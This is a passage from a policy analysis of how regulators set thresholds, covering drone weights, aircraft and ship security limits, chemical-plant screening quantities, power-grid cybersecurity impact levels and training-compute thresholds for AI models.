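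The FAA then used the same threshold in a rule with a different purpose. Remote ID requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position while flying, and the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2020) compares it to a "digital license plate". The FAA's final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), was meant to address national security and law enforcement as well as safety. It covers drones that their owners have to register, according to *3, 2, 1—Done! Remote ID Rule is Final* in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. Hobby drones of 250 grams or less are therefore exempt, as stated in the *Summary of FAA’s Final Rule on Remote ID* from the AMA, the hobby flyers' association.

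Reusing the register was practical because owners already knew whether they had to register, and the police can make little use of a broadcast identity unless they can connect it to a name. But the task force's 80-joule figure relates to how badly a drone would hurt someone if it fell, while a police officer near a prison or an airport wants to know who is flying the drone and why. A 240-gram drone would do much less damage than a 2-kilogram one if it fell on a prison guard, but with a good camera it can photograph his routine just as well.

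Weight is somewhat relevant to security because a heavier drone can usually carry a heavier load farther. Many of the drones that could carry weapons or drugs may therefore be too heavy for the exemption. But a drone's usefulness for spying depends on its camera, range and radio link, which manufacturers can improve without adding weight. The exemption also gives them a reason to keep drones below the threshold. In 2019 DJI launched a camera drone weighing 249 grams, much as French companies stop hiring at 49 workers.

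### The move to 100 grams

British regulators have since decided that 250 grams is too high for some duties. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) consulted on changes in late 2023 and received 3,499 responses. In its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), the CAA argued that the old limit may once have been appropriate but many highly capable drones now weigh less. It also reported that only 21% of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting, as an example of poor public knowledge of the rules.

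Since 1 January 2026, anyone flying a drone of 100 grams or more outdoors has had to pass a free online theory test, according to the CAA's notice *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules before taking off*. The consumer magazine T3 reports that owners must also register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it weighs at least 100 grams and has a camera.

The reform also exempted all drones below 100 grams from registration, with or without a camera. Previously, owners had to register very light camera drones unless they counted as toys, and the CAA found that neither users nor the police could be sure which ones did. The new rule covers fewer drones but is easier to understand.

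Of the respondents who expressed a view, 70% opposed extending the test to drones below 250 grams and 79% opposed a new weight threshold. But model aircraft flyers sent 77% of the online responses, and their average support for the two proposals was 14%, compared with 46% among everyone else. The results therefore reflect the views of the hobby flyers who mobilised more than those of the public.

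The CAA asked for views on limits between 50 and 100 grams, and concluded that drones below 100 grams pose limited safety and security risks. It did not derive the 100-gram limit from the energy of a fall. With the task force's inputs, a falling 100-gram drone has about 13 joules of kinetic energy, a sixth of what the task force was prepared to accept, so under the old model there is no reason to regulate it. The lower limit has to be justified by the value of educating pilots and by what a small drone can be used for. The CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document* mentions carrying illegal substances and capturing personal data.

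The CAA's plan for Remote ID follows that reasoning more closely than the US rule does. Weight would be one condition among several. The CAA wants light drones to broadcast their identity from 2028 if they weigh at least 100 grams and have a camera. Model aircraft, which can be much heavier, would be exempt if the pilot belongs to an authorised club, the aircraft is a low-risk type and the flight takes place at the club's declared site.

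The European Union may also lower its threshold. A European Commission plan from February 2026 proposed registration and Remote ID for all drones above 100 grams, to strengthen "identification and accountability" (DroneLife, 2026). One official told reporters that the aim was to link every drone to an operator, according to TRT World. In June the EU's aviation safety agency circulated draft text that would lower the limit for registration and training from 250 to 100 grams (DroneXL, 2026). If that is the aim, any exemption by weight is a compromise for the sake of cost and convenience, but a 100-gram limit would exempt fewer drones than a 250-gram one.

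### How aircraft security borrowed 12,500 pounds

The FAA has long defined a "large aircraft" as one with a maximum certificated take-off weight of more than 12,500 pounds (5,670 kilograms). It wrote this definition for general aviation law, not to estimate what a hijacker could destroy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress used the same weight in the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which required a security programme for charter airlines flying aircraft of that size. The Act also created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which called its version the Twelve-Five programme. The programme came to cover scheduled, charter and cargo flights above the weight limit that were not under a stricter programme.

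These rules applied mainly to businesses that sold transport, so a company could fly its own executives in an identical jet without a security programme. The TSA's *Large Aircraft Security Program, Other Aircraft Operator Security Program* (2008) proposed to end that difference by covering nearly every operator of aircraft above 12,500 pounds, including private owners. The proposal would have raised the number of operators with a security programme from about 650 to about 10,000, and 315 airports would also have needed one.

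The duties were far heavier than a web form. Operators would have had to:

- check the criminal records of their flight crews using fingerprints
- send passengers' names to an approved company for comparison with terrorist watch-lists
- search property on board for people hiding in it
- pay for an outside audit every two years.

TSA's main reason was that, because airlines had become harder to attack, terrorists might instead hijack private aircraft and use them as missiles. It also pointed out that many corporate jets were the same size as aircraft it already regulated, and that a single programme would replace several overlapping ones. These are good reasons for looking at private aircraft, but not for setting the line at 12,500 pounds. TSA said it chose that weight because the industry was familiar with the FAA's definition and because it believed aircraft of this size posed a potential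 risk.

Business aviation groups objected that TSA had never justified the number. TSA said it had studied attack scenarios and concluded that the benefits of the lower threshold justified the extra cost. But it also acknowledged that heavier aircraft could do more damage in one of those scenarios, and asked whether 45,500 kilograms, which the proposal converts to 100,309.3 pounds, would be a logical alternative. Some of its stricter rules for charter flights already applied above that weight. TSA was evidently not certain about the lower threshold, since it invited comments on one eight times as high.

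The proposal also shows that small operators had trouble with lighter duties. Most companies in the Twelve-Five programme could not judge whether a pilot's criminal record was disqualifying, so TSA had taken over the task. Extending a rule to many more actors can also create security risks. TSA did not want to give the terrorist watch-list to 10,000 operators because it feared the list would leak.

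After the objections, TSA officials discussed a higher weight threshold, but the agency eventually withdrew the proposal. The 12,500-pound threshold still applied to the commercial operators it already covered.

### What weight reveals about an aircraft attack

Comparing kinetic energies is a rough way to test the borrowed number. The masses of the two heavier aircraft in this table are TSA's weight thresholds, while the light aircraft's mass and all the speeds are round figures chosen for illustration.

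| Aircraft | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seat light aircraft | 1,100 kg | 60 m/s | 2 million joules |
| Turboprop or small jet at 12,500 pounds | 5,670 kg | 150 m/s | 64 million joules |
| Small airliner at 45,500 kg | 45,500 kg | 200 m/s | 910 million joules |

The aircraft at the 12,500-pound limit is about five times as heavy as the light one but has 32 times the kinetic energy, because it also flies faster and energy rises with the square of speed. This supports exempting the lightest aircraft. But energy keeps rising above the limit, and the small airliner has 14 times as much as the aircraft at the limit. The figures therefore don't show a natural boundary at 12,500 pounds, and a limit of 10,000 or 20,000 pounds would fit them equally well.

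Impact is also only part of the harm. Aviation fuel releases about 43 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so a kilogram and a half holds as much energy as the motion of the 12,500-pound aircraft. It releases that energy more slowly, but a fire may do more damage than the collision. Cargo matters too, because half a kilogram of TNT releases about as much energy as the light aircraft's impact, and a toxic substance can do harm with hardly any energy. The target may matter most, since a light aircraft would do little to a thick concrete wall but could kill many people in a crowd. Take-off weight partly reflects how much fuel and cargo an aircraft can carry, but not what it might hit.

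Official reviewers have generally considered light aircraft a minor threat. In 2009 the homeland security department's inspector general concluded that general aviation posed only limited and mostly hypothetical threats, and reported that TSA's intelligence office thought most such aircraft were too light to do significant damage. These findings support an exemption for the smallest aircraft and cast some doubt on extending the full programme to private operators. They apply much less to the heaviest general aviation aircraft, such as corporate jets, where the case for TSA's proposal was strongest.

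### When a borrowed number is defensible

Borrowing an existing threshold saves work for the regulator and the people it regulates. Operators already know whether their aircraft are above or below 12,500 pounds, so no one has to weigh them again. If the threshold is only roughly right and the duties are light, this convenience may matter more than a better estimate.

A borrowed number can also look more rigorous than it is. The 250-gram limit for drones was calculated for a different danger, with a lethality curve that assumed a nuclear war, but people who see it in a rule will probably assume that someone measured the danger that rule addresses. Regulators who adopt the number should therefore find out what it was calculated for and on what assumptions. The task force made this possible by publishing its formula, which DJI reran about a year later, whereas a number chosen because the industry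 knows it has no comparable formula to rerun.

The regulator should then start from the harm that its own rule addresses and see whether it arrives near the old number. For a rule against anonymous filming, it would probably start with cameras and might never consider weight. If the rule is meant to stop aircraft being used as missiles, the regulator would start with energy, fuel and payload, which are reasons to use weight but leave a wide range of possible limits. It can then choose a limit within that range based on how much each duty costs. Within TSA's range of 12,500 to 100,309 pounds, a cheap notification duty could start near the bottom, while audits and passenger checks would need a stronger justification for each group of aircraft.

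### Ships and small boats

The International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, in force since 2004, covers passenger ships of any size on international voyages, but cargo ships only from 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume rather than its weight. The code took this limit from the international convention on safety at sea, of which it is part. Tonnage is a reasonable guide to how much a cargo ship can carry and how much damage its loss would do, but an attacker may prefer a smaller vessel. In October 2000 suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors aboard the American destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden. In 2008 the US homeland security department published a separate strategy for small vessels because it feared that terrorists could fill one with explosives, fire weapons from it, or use it to smuggle people and weapons into the country. Most such boats are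 fishing or pleasure craft, and there are far too many for each to have a ship's security plan, so lowering the tonnage limit would be an expensive way to find the few that pose a threat.

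## Setting a threshold by quantity or capacity: chemical plants and the power grid

Chemical regulators also have to find a few dangerous sites among many harmless ones. From 2007 to 2023, the US government did this by requiring companies above a quantity threshold to answer questions before it required any security measures. Regulators of the North American power grid instead use a capacity threshold to reduce the security duties of smaller power stations without removing them entirely.

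### From a chemical inventory to a security plan

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) let the Department of Homeland Security regulate sites whose chemicals terrorists might steal or release. The process had four steps:

1. The department listed more than 300 chemicals and gave each a screening quantity. A company that held at least that much had to complete an online questionnaire, the Top-Screen.
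2. The department used the answers to assess the risk of an attack on the site, and told most companies that they had no further duties.
3. It sorted the remaining "high-risk" sites into four tiers.
4. Each high-risk site wrote a security plan, which inspectors checked, and the higher tiers had to meet stricter expectations.

The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, including ones on fences, staff vetting, training and incident reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the government gave guidance but did not require specific measures.

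By 2015 about 37,000 sites had reported their chemicals, and the department rated about 2,900 of them, or 8%, as high-risk, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The programme had about 3,300 high-risk sites when it ended, according to an official notice reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023).

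This design can save a lot of money. Suppose, as before, that a questionnaire costs a company $500 and full protection costs $100,000 a year. Protecting all 37,000 sites would cost $3.7 billion a year. Giving all of them questionnaires and protecting only 2,900 would cost about $309 million in the first year, a twelfth as much. Because a harmless site pays only for the questionnaire, the regulator can set the threshold quantity low, even if that brings in many harmless sites. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute in the same way for AI models.

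Under-inclusion is harder to correct because a site below the screening quantity never reports, so nobody assesses it, however dangerous its location. The method also needs enough officials to assess the sites that do report. GAO estimated in 2013 that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans it had already received.

### Separate quantities for release and theft

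A chemical could be on the list because of more than one risk, with a different reporting threshold for each. For chlorine, the threshold was 2,500 pounds for the risk that an attacker might release it on site and 500 pounds for the risk that someone might steal it.

For the risk of release, the department mostly borrowed quantities from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on preventing chemical accidents, which the agency had based on how toxic a substance is and how easily it spreads through the air. These quantities suit security rules much better than the borrowed 12,500-pound limit for aircraft does, because a cloud of chlorine does the same damage whether a valve fails or someone deliberately opens it.

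Stolen chemicals would cause harm away from the site, possibly in a more crowded place, so smaller amounts matter. For a few of the most toxic substances, the reporting quantity was 100 grams. Only stock in containers suitable for transport counted toward the theft quantities, because a thief cannot take a fixed storage tank.

Companies could avoid the rule by keeping smaller amounts of the listed chemicals. The department told Congress that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or otherwise changed their holdings. Some would probably have done so anyway, and smaller stocks may mean more deliveries by road. But as with the explosives depot in the discussion of Kaplow's model, this avoidance mostly benefits the public, because a smaller tank can release less gas.

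### What auditors found

GAO's 2013 audit criticised how the department assigned sites to tiers. The method considered deaths and injuries but left out economic damage, so a plant could rank too low if an attack on it would kill nobody but would cut off an essential ingredient for a whole industry. The method also left out how vulnerable each site was. This second omission is easier to justify, because if good defences lowered a site's tier, a company could build a fence, move down a tier and then stop maintaining the fence.

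The department also relied on what companies told it. Each site with a toxic chemical reported a "distance of concern", the radius within which a gas cloud could kill or seriously injure people. In 2015 GAO checked a sample and estimated that 44% of roughly 6,400 sites with such chemicals had reported the wrong distance. A company may make such an error in good faith, but it can still exempt a dangerous site from the rules or impose them on a harmless one.

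Some sites never reported. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It had held far more ammonium nitrate than the screening quantity, but it had not submitted a Top-Screen, and the department did not know about it. Officials then compared their records with other agencies' records to look for more such sites. A threshold based on self-reporting needs such a check, because the worst-run companies may be the least likely to know the rule.

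Sites in the programme could have outdated duties. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade.

### The programme since July 2023

Congress let the legal authority for CFATS expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate two days before the deadline. Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened companies, kept newcomers out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work.

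GAO found mixed evidence of duplication. In 2021 it compared CFATS with eight other federal chemical programmes and, according to the Congressional Research Service, found some overlapping requirements in six of them. It also found possible gaps, because the law excluded certain kinds of facility from CFATS. Overlap is a good reason to accept another agency's inspection instead of repeating it, but a weaker reason to stop requiring sites to report that they hold the chemicals. The claim about newcomers applies mainly to the 8% of reporting sites that had to do more than report.

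CISA, the cyber and infrastructure agency that ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites, enforce security plans or require companies to report their chemicals, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It offers voluntary help instead. Companies can no longer use the programme to check staff against the federal terrorist watch-list. Mitch and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that CISA still could not enforce the standards. Leaders of chemical industry associations are pushing to revive them, according to the compliance company 3E. This suggests that the companies they represent found the burden tolerable, though established firms may also object less than newcomers to rules that make it harder to enter the market.

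The lapse ended the requirement to fill out the questionnaire as well as the requirement for security measures such as fences. Sites that were high-risk in 2023 may have kept their guards, and CISA still knows where those sites are. But a plant that has started storing chlorine since then has had no duty to tell CISA, so the old list becomes less useful every year.

### Three levels of impact on the power grid

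The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards apply to the bulk electric system, which is broadly the high-voltage network and the power stations that feed it, and leave out local distribution.

In the first versions of the standards, each company used its own method to decide which of its assets were critical. The computer systems supporting those assets had to meet every requirement, while the rest had no duties. NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022) describes how this changed after FERC ordered a revision. Common criteria replaced the companies' own methods, and every computer system that could affect the bulk grid within 15 minutes received one of three ratings:

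- High impact: systems in control centres that oversee large parts of the grid, such as a centre that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation.
- Medium impact: systems in smaller control centres, in major substations, and in power stations where one shared system could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more.
- Low impact: all the others.

Each computer system is rated separately, so one site can have systems at several levels. A system that can shut down 1,500 megawatts at a large power station is medium-impact, while one that controls a single 20-megawatt generator on the same site is low-impact.

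### Where 1,500 megawatts comes from

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. The operators responsible for this, called balancing authorities, keep a contingency reserve, which is spare capacity that can quickly replace a failed power station. NERC explains that 1,500 megawatts is the average reserve. An operator can normally replace a smaller loss without help but may not have enough ready to replace a larger one.

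This gives the number a better basis than the aircraft weight limits have. The consequences of a failure on the grid change once the reserve runs out, whereas the weight limits mark no natural boundary. The figure is an average, so it will be too high for an operator with a small reserve and too low for one with a large reserve.

The criterion also led companies to make their plants safer. If a power station runs two 800-megawatt units on one control network, a single fault or intrusion could stop both, and the potential loss of 1,600 megawatts makes the shared system medium-impact. If the company gives each unit its own network, each network controls only 800 megawatts and is low-impact. Many companies did this to avoid heavier duties, much as French firms stop at 49 workers, but the separation also reduced the damage that one intrusion could cause.

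### Reduced duties for low-impact systems

Low-impact systems never became exempt under the new criteria. At the time of NERC's review, each site that contained them needed a cybersecurity plan covering five areas:

- reminders to staff about good security practice
- control over who can physically reach the equipment
- limits on electronic connections to the site, so that only necessary traffic passes
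- a plan for responding to incidents
- checks for malicious software on laptops and memory sticks before anyone connects them.

Replacing all-or-nothing coverage with three impact levels brought millions of devices under the standards. To keep the work manageable, NERC set most of the low-impact duties for the site as a whole. For example, one firewall at the edge of a substation can protect everything inside it. High- and medium-impact systems have some duties for each device, such as installing security updates. NERC argued that device-by-device rules for every small site would draw attention and money away from the systems that matter most.

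### When small power stations add up

The 1,500-megawatt criterion applies to each location separately. According to NERC, the vast majority of power stations with low-impact systems produce less than 500 megawatts. Four 400-megawatt stations are each well below the limit, but together they produce 1,600 megawatts, as much as the pair of large units that would count as medium-impact.

The sum hardly matters for accidents. If each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in a given hour, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same hour is one in a trillion. But the failures are not independent if an attacker strikes all four on purpose, which is a particular risk if they share a supplier or a piece of software. The harm that exempt or lightly regulated actors could cause can therefore add up, and a threshold applied to each actor separately does not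 account for the total.

GAO raised this objection in 2019, when it found that the analysis behind the threshold had not evaluated a coordinated attack on scattered targets that each fall below the threshold. Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks* (2019) explains that the analysis considered the loss of one facility and assumed that a nearby region could replace the lost power. If that region has also been attacked, it may have no power to spare.

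Adding up the stations' capacities can also exaggerate the danger. If the four stations were in four different balancing areas, each area would lose only 400 megawatts, which its own reserve might cover. If it did, an attacker would need to concentrate on one area or disable many more stations. Still, NERC's staff concluded from industry data that control over enough low-impact sites could disturb an entire interconnection, one of the few large networks that make up the continent's grid.

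Lowering the threshold would be expensive and would only partly solve the problem, because any single-site threshold exempts some combination of smaller sites. At 300 megawatts, the four stations would have the full medium-impact duties, but six 250-megawatt stations would still total 1,500 megawatts with each one below the threshold.

Light duties at every site can reduce this danger more than their effect on a single site suggests. Imagine that an attacker tries to disable ten 400-megawatt stations and needs to succeed at four. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, the attacker has an 83% chance of disabling at least four. If basic protection lowers the chance at each station to 20%, that figure falls to 12%. The protection divides the chance of losing any one station by 2.5 and the chance of the combined attack succeeding by about seven. This advantage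 disappears if one stolen password gives access to all ten stations, so the duties also have to protect whatever the sites share.

### The response to coordinated attacks

In December 2020 investigators revealed that attackers had compromised Orion, a widely used network-management program from SolarWinds. Two months later NERC's board withdrew a proposed change to the criteria for control centres, saying it needed to be cautious about any change that might let more systems count as low-impact. It also ordered the 2022 review of the low-impact category.

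The review team kept the criteria and recommended more duties. It argued that each low-impact system poses little risk on its own, because the grid can withstand the loss of any single part, whether lightning or a hacker causes it. It proposed that companies check the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login information in transit, and detect malicious communications. These duties would apply only at sites that outsiders can reach over a network. Remote access is probably a better proxy than megawatts for the risk of a coordinated attack, because a station that nobody can reach remotely is hard to include in one.

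FERC has approved the new duties in two stages. In March 2023 it accepted requirements on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) reports. FERC's acting chairman, Willie Phillips, said in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that the vast majority of bulk-grid assets were low-impact and that their number was likely to grow. In March 2026 FERC's *Order No. 918* (2026) approved the review team's three recommendations as a standard called CIP-003-11. The order took effect on 26 May 2026. Companies must comply on the timetable in NERC's implementation plan, and the previous version of the standard applies until CIP-003-11 replaces it.

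Two individual commenters, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard was incomplete. Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect intruders but not to respond to them. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and barriers to stop an intruder moving from a small site's network into more important systems. FERC replied that low-impact sites must already have incident response plans, that the new controls would make such movement harder, and that NERC was working on further guidance. The response plans only partly address Haddad's objection because, as FERC acknowledged, the standard explicitly requires a response only when an incident disrupts a system. It therefore doesn't explicitly require companies to act against an intruder who waits quietly in many small sites before attacking.

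FERC also declined to order a new study of threats to low-impact systems, reasoning that it would duplicate NERC's existing work. It rejected Haddad's proposal for a federal task force to help small utilities, saying the proposal was outside the scope of the rule.

The duties cost little by the standards of security regulation. FERC expects new paperwork to cost each of the 1,673 entities under the grid's security standards about $15,000 over three years. Each of the 406 small entities would also spend about $19,000 once on implementation, for a total of about $34,000. FERC did not exempt the small entities because a small utility's equipment can be as useful in a coordinated attack as a large one's.

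If every entity spent $34,000, the total would be about $57 million. Estimates of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States start at about $4 billion. At that figure, the controls would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of one such blackout by 1.4 percentage points. Large utilities have many sites and will spend more. If the total were ten times higher, the controls would have to lower the chance by 14 percentage points, and the case for them would depend much more on how likely an attack that causes such a blackout is.

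Even a minimum duty for every low-impact site applies only within the bulk electric system. The 8-kilowatt solar installations on about 200,000 homes also add up to 1,600 megawatts, but the NERC standards cover none of them. If many of those installations take instructions from one manufacturer's servers, it would make more sense to regulate the manufacturer than the households.

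## Choosing what to measure for AI developers

No physical quantity of an AI model tracks harm as directly as the amount of chlorine in a tank or the capacity of a power station in megawatts, so regulators have to choose among looser measures. The main candidates are training compute, tested capability, training cost, the developer's revenue or research spending, and the number of users.

### Five tests for a measure

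Five questions help to compare them:

- Relation to harm: do higher values go with greater harm potential?
- Timing: does the regulator learn the value before the harm can occur?
- Cost: how much work does it take to measure?
- Outside verification: can anyone except the developer check it?
- Incentive: what will developers do to stay below the threshold, and will that make the public safer?

How early a developer should know the measurement depends on the harm. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, even halfway through training, so a rule against theft works best with a measurement the developer knows before training starts.

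Ideally, a threshold will encourage developers to reduce risk, as the chemical companies did when they cut their stocks. The concern is that developers may just stay below it, like the firms that stopped hiring at 49 employees.

Verification matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says this happened with an earlier New York rule on AI. Many companies showed no sign of complying, and outsiders could not tell which were exempt and which were breaking the law.

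### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler ranked 11 possible measures. Training compute was the only one they rated high on ease of measurement, difficulty of evasion and outside verification. They rated its correlation with risk as only medium, below that of capability tests. The ranking is their own first-pass judgement and does not come from an experiment, but they give reasons for it:

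- Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan their compute carefully in advance. A regulator can therefore require them to protect the weights from the first day of training.
- A cloud company that checks a customer's compute does not need to see the design of the model or the data.
- With a given algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. Evasion then makes the model safer, whereas a developer could lower a test score without changing what the model can really do.

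They also propose that, as a general rule, cruder measures should trigger duties that are lighter and easier to lift. High training compute can justify requiring a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and take some precautions. If the tests show that the model is harmless, the developer should be free to drop the precautions.

A rough calculation shows when a first filter of this kind is worthwhile. Suppose that developers train 500 models in a year and that a thorough test costs $2 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If only 30 exceed a compute threshold, testing just those would cost $60 million and save $940 million. The regulator has to weigh that saving against the expected harm from any dangerous models among the other 470. Suppose that each dangerous model has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and that testing and protecting it would halve the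 expected harm. If a stolen model could do $1 billion of damage, each miss costs $5 million on average, and the filter is worthwhile unless it misses at least 188 dangerous models. If a stolen model could do $100 billion of damage, each miss costs $500 million on average, and two misses outweigh the saving.

So it matters how often a compute threshold misses a dangerous model. Compute is linked to risk only through loss and then capability, and the correlation weakens with each imperfect link. If the three links (compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk) each had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

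The later links are probably weaker. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and capabilities can seem to jump suddenly when a test accepts only exactly right answers. The risk a capability creates depends on things outside the model, such as how many attackers want to use it, whether it helps them more than it helps defenders, and how well society copes with attacks.

### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

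The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Developers can make up for less compute with better training methods or better data, for example by removing duplicates. She also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can show that a particular threshold is in the right place.

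Her evidence includes a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly outscore much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B also easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the number of parameters is not the amount of compute. A common rule of thumb is

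compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, which gives 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much compute. BLOOM, with about 370 billion tokens, took roughly half as much compute as the small Llama.

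A weaker version of Hooker's point holds, since a model trained with a fifth of Falcon's compute beat it within a year. But all these models used well under 10^25 operations, so a threshold at that level would have exempted them all. The leaderboard also measured general performance, which gave little evidence of whether any of the models could help an attacker.

Hooker's other examples of harm are toxic text and leaks of private data, which occur in models far below the legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler disagree with her less here than it seems, because they also want privacy rules to apply to every general-purpose model, whatever its compute. They criticize her essay for paying too little attention to how a threshold can be used, for example as a first filter.

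At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it would bear the cost of some of these rules. One of the paper's arguments is that multilingual models, which Cohere makes, need more compute for each extra language. Despite Cohere's interest, the argument may be right, since teaching a model Swahili and Korean takes more compute without obviously making it better at breaking into computers.

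Cohere compared compute with electrical wattage, which is a poor guide to danger unless one knows whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It said compute leaves out the content of the training data, the setting in which people use the model, and any training to make the model behave safely. All three matter to a hospital choosing software. The last two matter much less when the risk is theft, because a thief chooses the setting and can retrain the stolen model to remove its safeguards. The training data still matters, since a model that has seen little about viruses is probably less useful to someone trying to make one.

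Cohere expected developers to stay under a compute threshold by improving models in ways that use little compute. It also saw a loophole in the 2023 US executive order, which set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping the share of such data low.

### Evidence since the first reasoning models

Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual. In September 2024, soon after they wrote, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model far outperformed other leading models in mathematics and programming. Its release is central to the argument of *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that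 the much smaller o1-mini also beat many leading models in those subjects, though training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

Post-training had also outgrown the roughly 1% of training compute that Heim and Koessler thought too small to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%, and that many expected the share to rise. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the approach of improving models through ever larger pre-training runs was ending. Extra computation during use can also improve a finished model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues, but measures of training compute don't include it.

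Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation used to train AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was generally more capable, so ranking the two by training compute would have put the less capable model first.

However, a filter only has to catch the dangerous models, not rank all models correctly. A threshold well below both models would have covered them, while one just below GPT-4.5 would have missed the better model. The evidence therefore counts mainly against thresholds close to the largest existing training runs. Compute can probably still distinguish a university project from a leading company's model, because the two may differ by a factor of thousands, but it has become unreliable for comparing models that differ by a factor of two or three.

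Most of this evidence comes from comparing a few models, and it relies on estimates because OpenAI did not publish its figures. Outsiders can verify compute in principle, but in 2025 the public still had only estimates.

### Deciding which operations count

Besides fine-tuning and artificial training data, Ball and Ramakrishnan list other work that may count toward a model's total compute. For example, it is unclear whether the repeated part of a run counts twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether all customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning while customers use it.

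The hardest of their questions concerns automated research. A regulated model might discover a much more efficient design, which the developer could then use to train a powerful new model with compute below the threshold. Regulating the new model because of its origins would require officials to judge how much of the discovery came from the earlier model and how much from human researchers.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could exploit such gaps, omitting much of their work if the rules ignored repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. It proposes counting both, along with any larger "teacher" model used to train a smaller one, but not openly available resources.

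The choice of what to count can decide who falls under the law. A developer might use 8 × 10^24 operations on its final run, 10^24 on an abandoned branch and 1.5 × 10^24 on artificial data. The narrowest rule counts only the final run, which is below the European threshold of 10^25, while the broadest counts all three, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it.

Heim and Koessler consider such details unimportant because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, the difference in the example equals about ten weeks of growth. That is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but less so for a company close to the threshold, which needs to know whether it is breaking the law, or for officials who must audit a company that claims to be just under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that US states might answer the questions differently, so the same model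 would be regulated in one state and exempt in another.

### The California Report's four families

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four families:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of making the model, in compute or money
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding weaknesses in software
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

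They recommend choosing the family of measures that fits the rule's purpose. If the aim is to protect start-ups, headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If it is to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, a test of that capability is the natural measure. The US limit on lead in children's products similarly relies on tests of the product itself.

The report concludes that regulators should not use compute alone. It repeats many of the earlier objections and adds that compute takes no account of how a model spreads through the economy. If lawmakers use compute at all, the report suggests it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. An earlier draft drew more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who commented on the thresholds accepted that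 they had significant flaws.

Researchers also remain divided over compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three camps: one supports the thresholds if regulators design them well, another would avoid them, and a third would use compute only together with measures more closely tied to risk. The last two camps differ mainly on whether those other measures are ready to use.

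### Testing what a model can do

Testing whether a model can break into a computer measures the potential for harm much more directly than counting the operations used to train it. A threshold based on this test covers a small model that has learned to do this and exempts a large one that has not. If a developer responds by removing the capability, the threshold has reduced the risk as intended.

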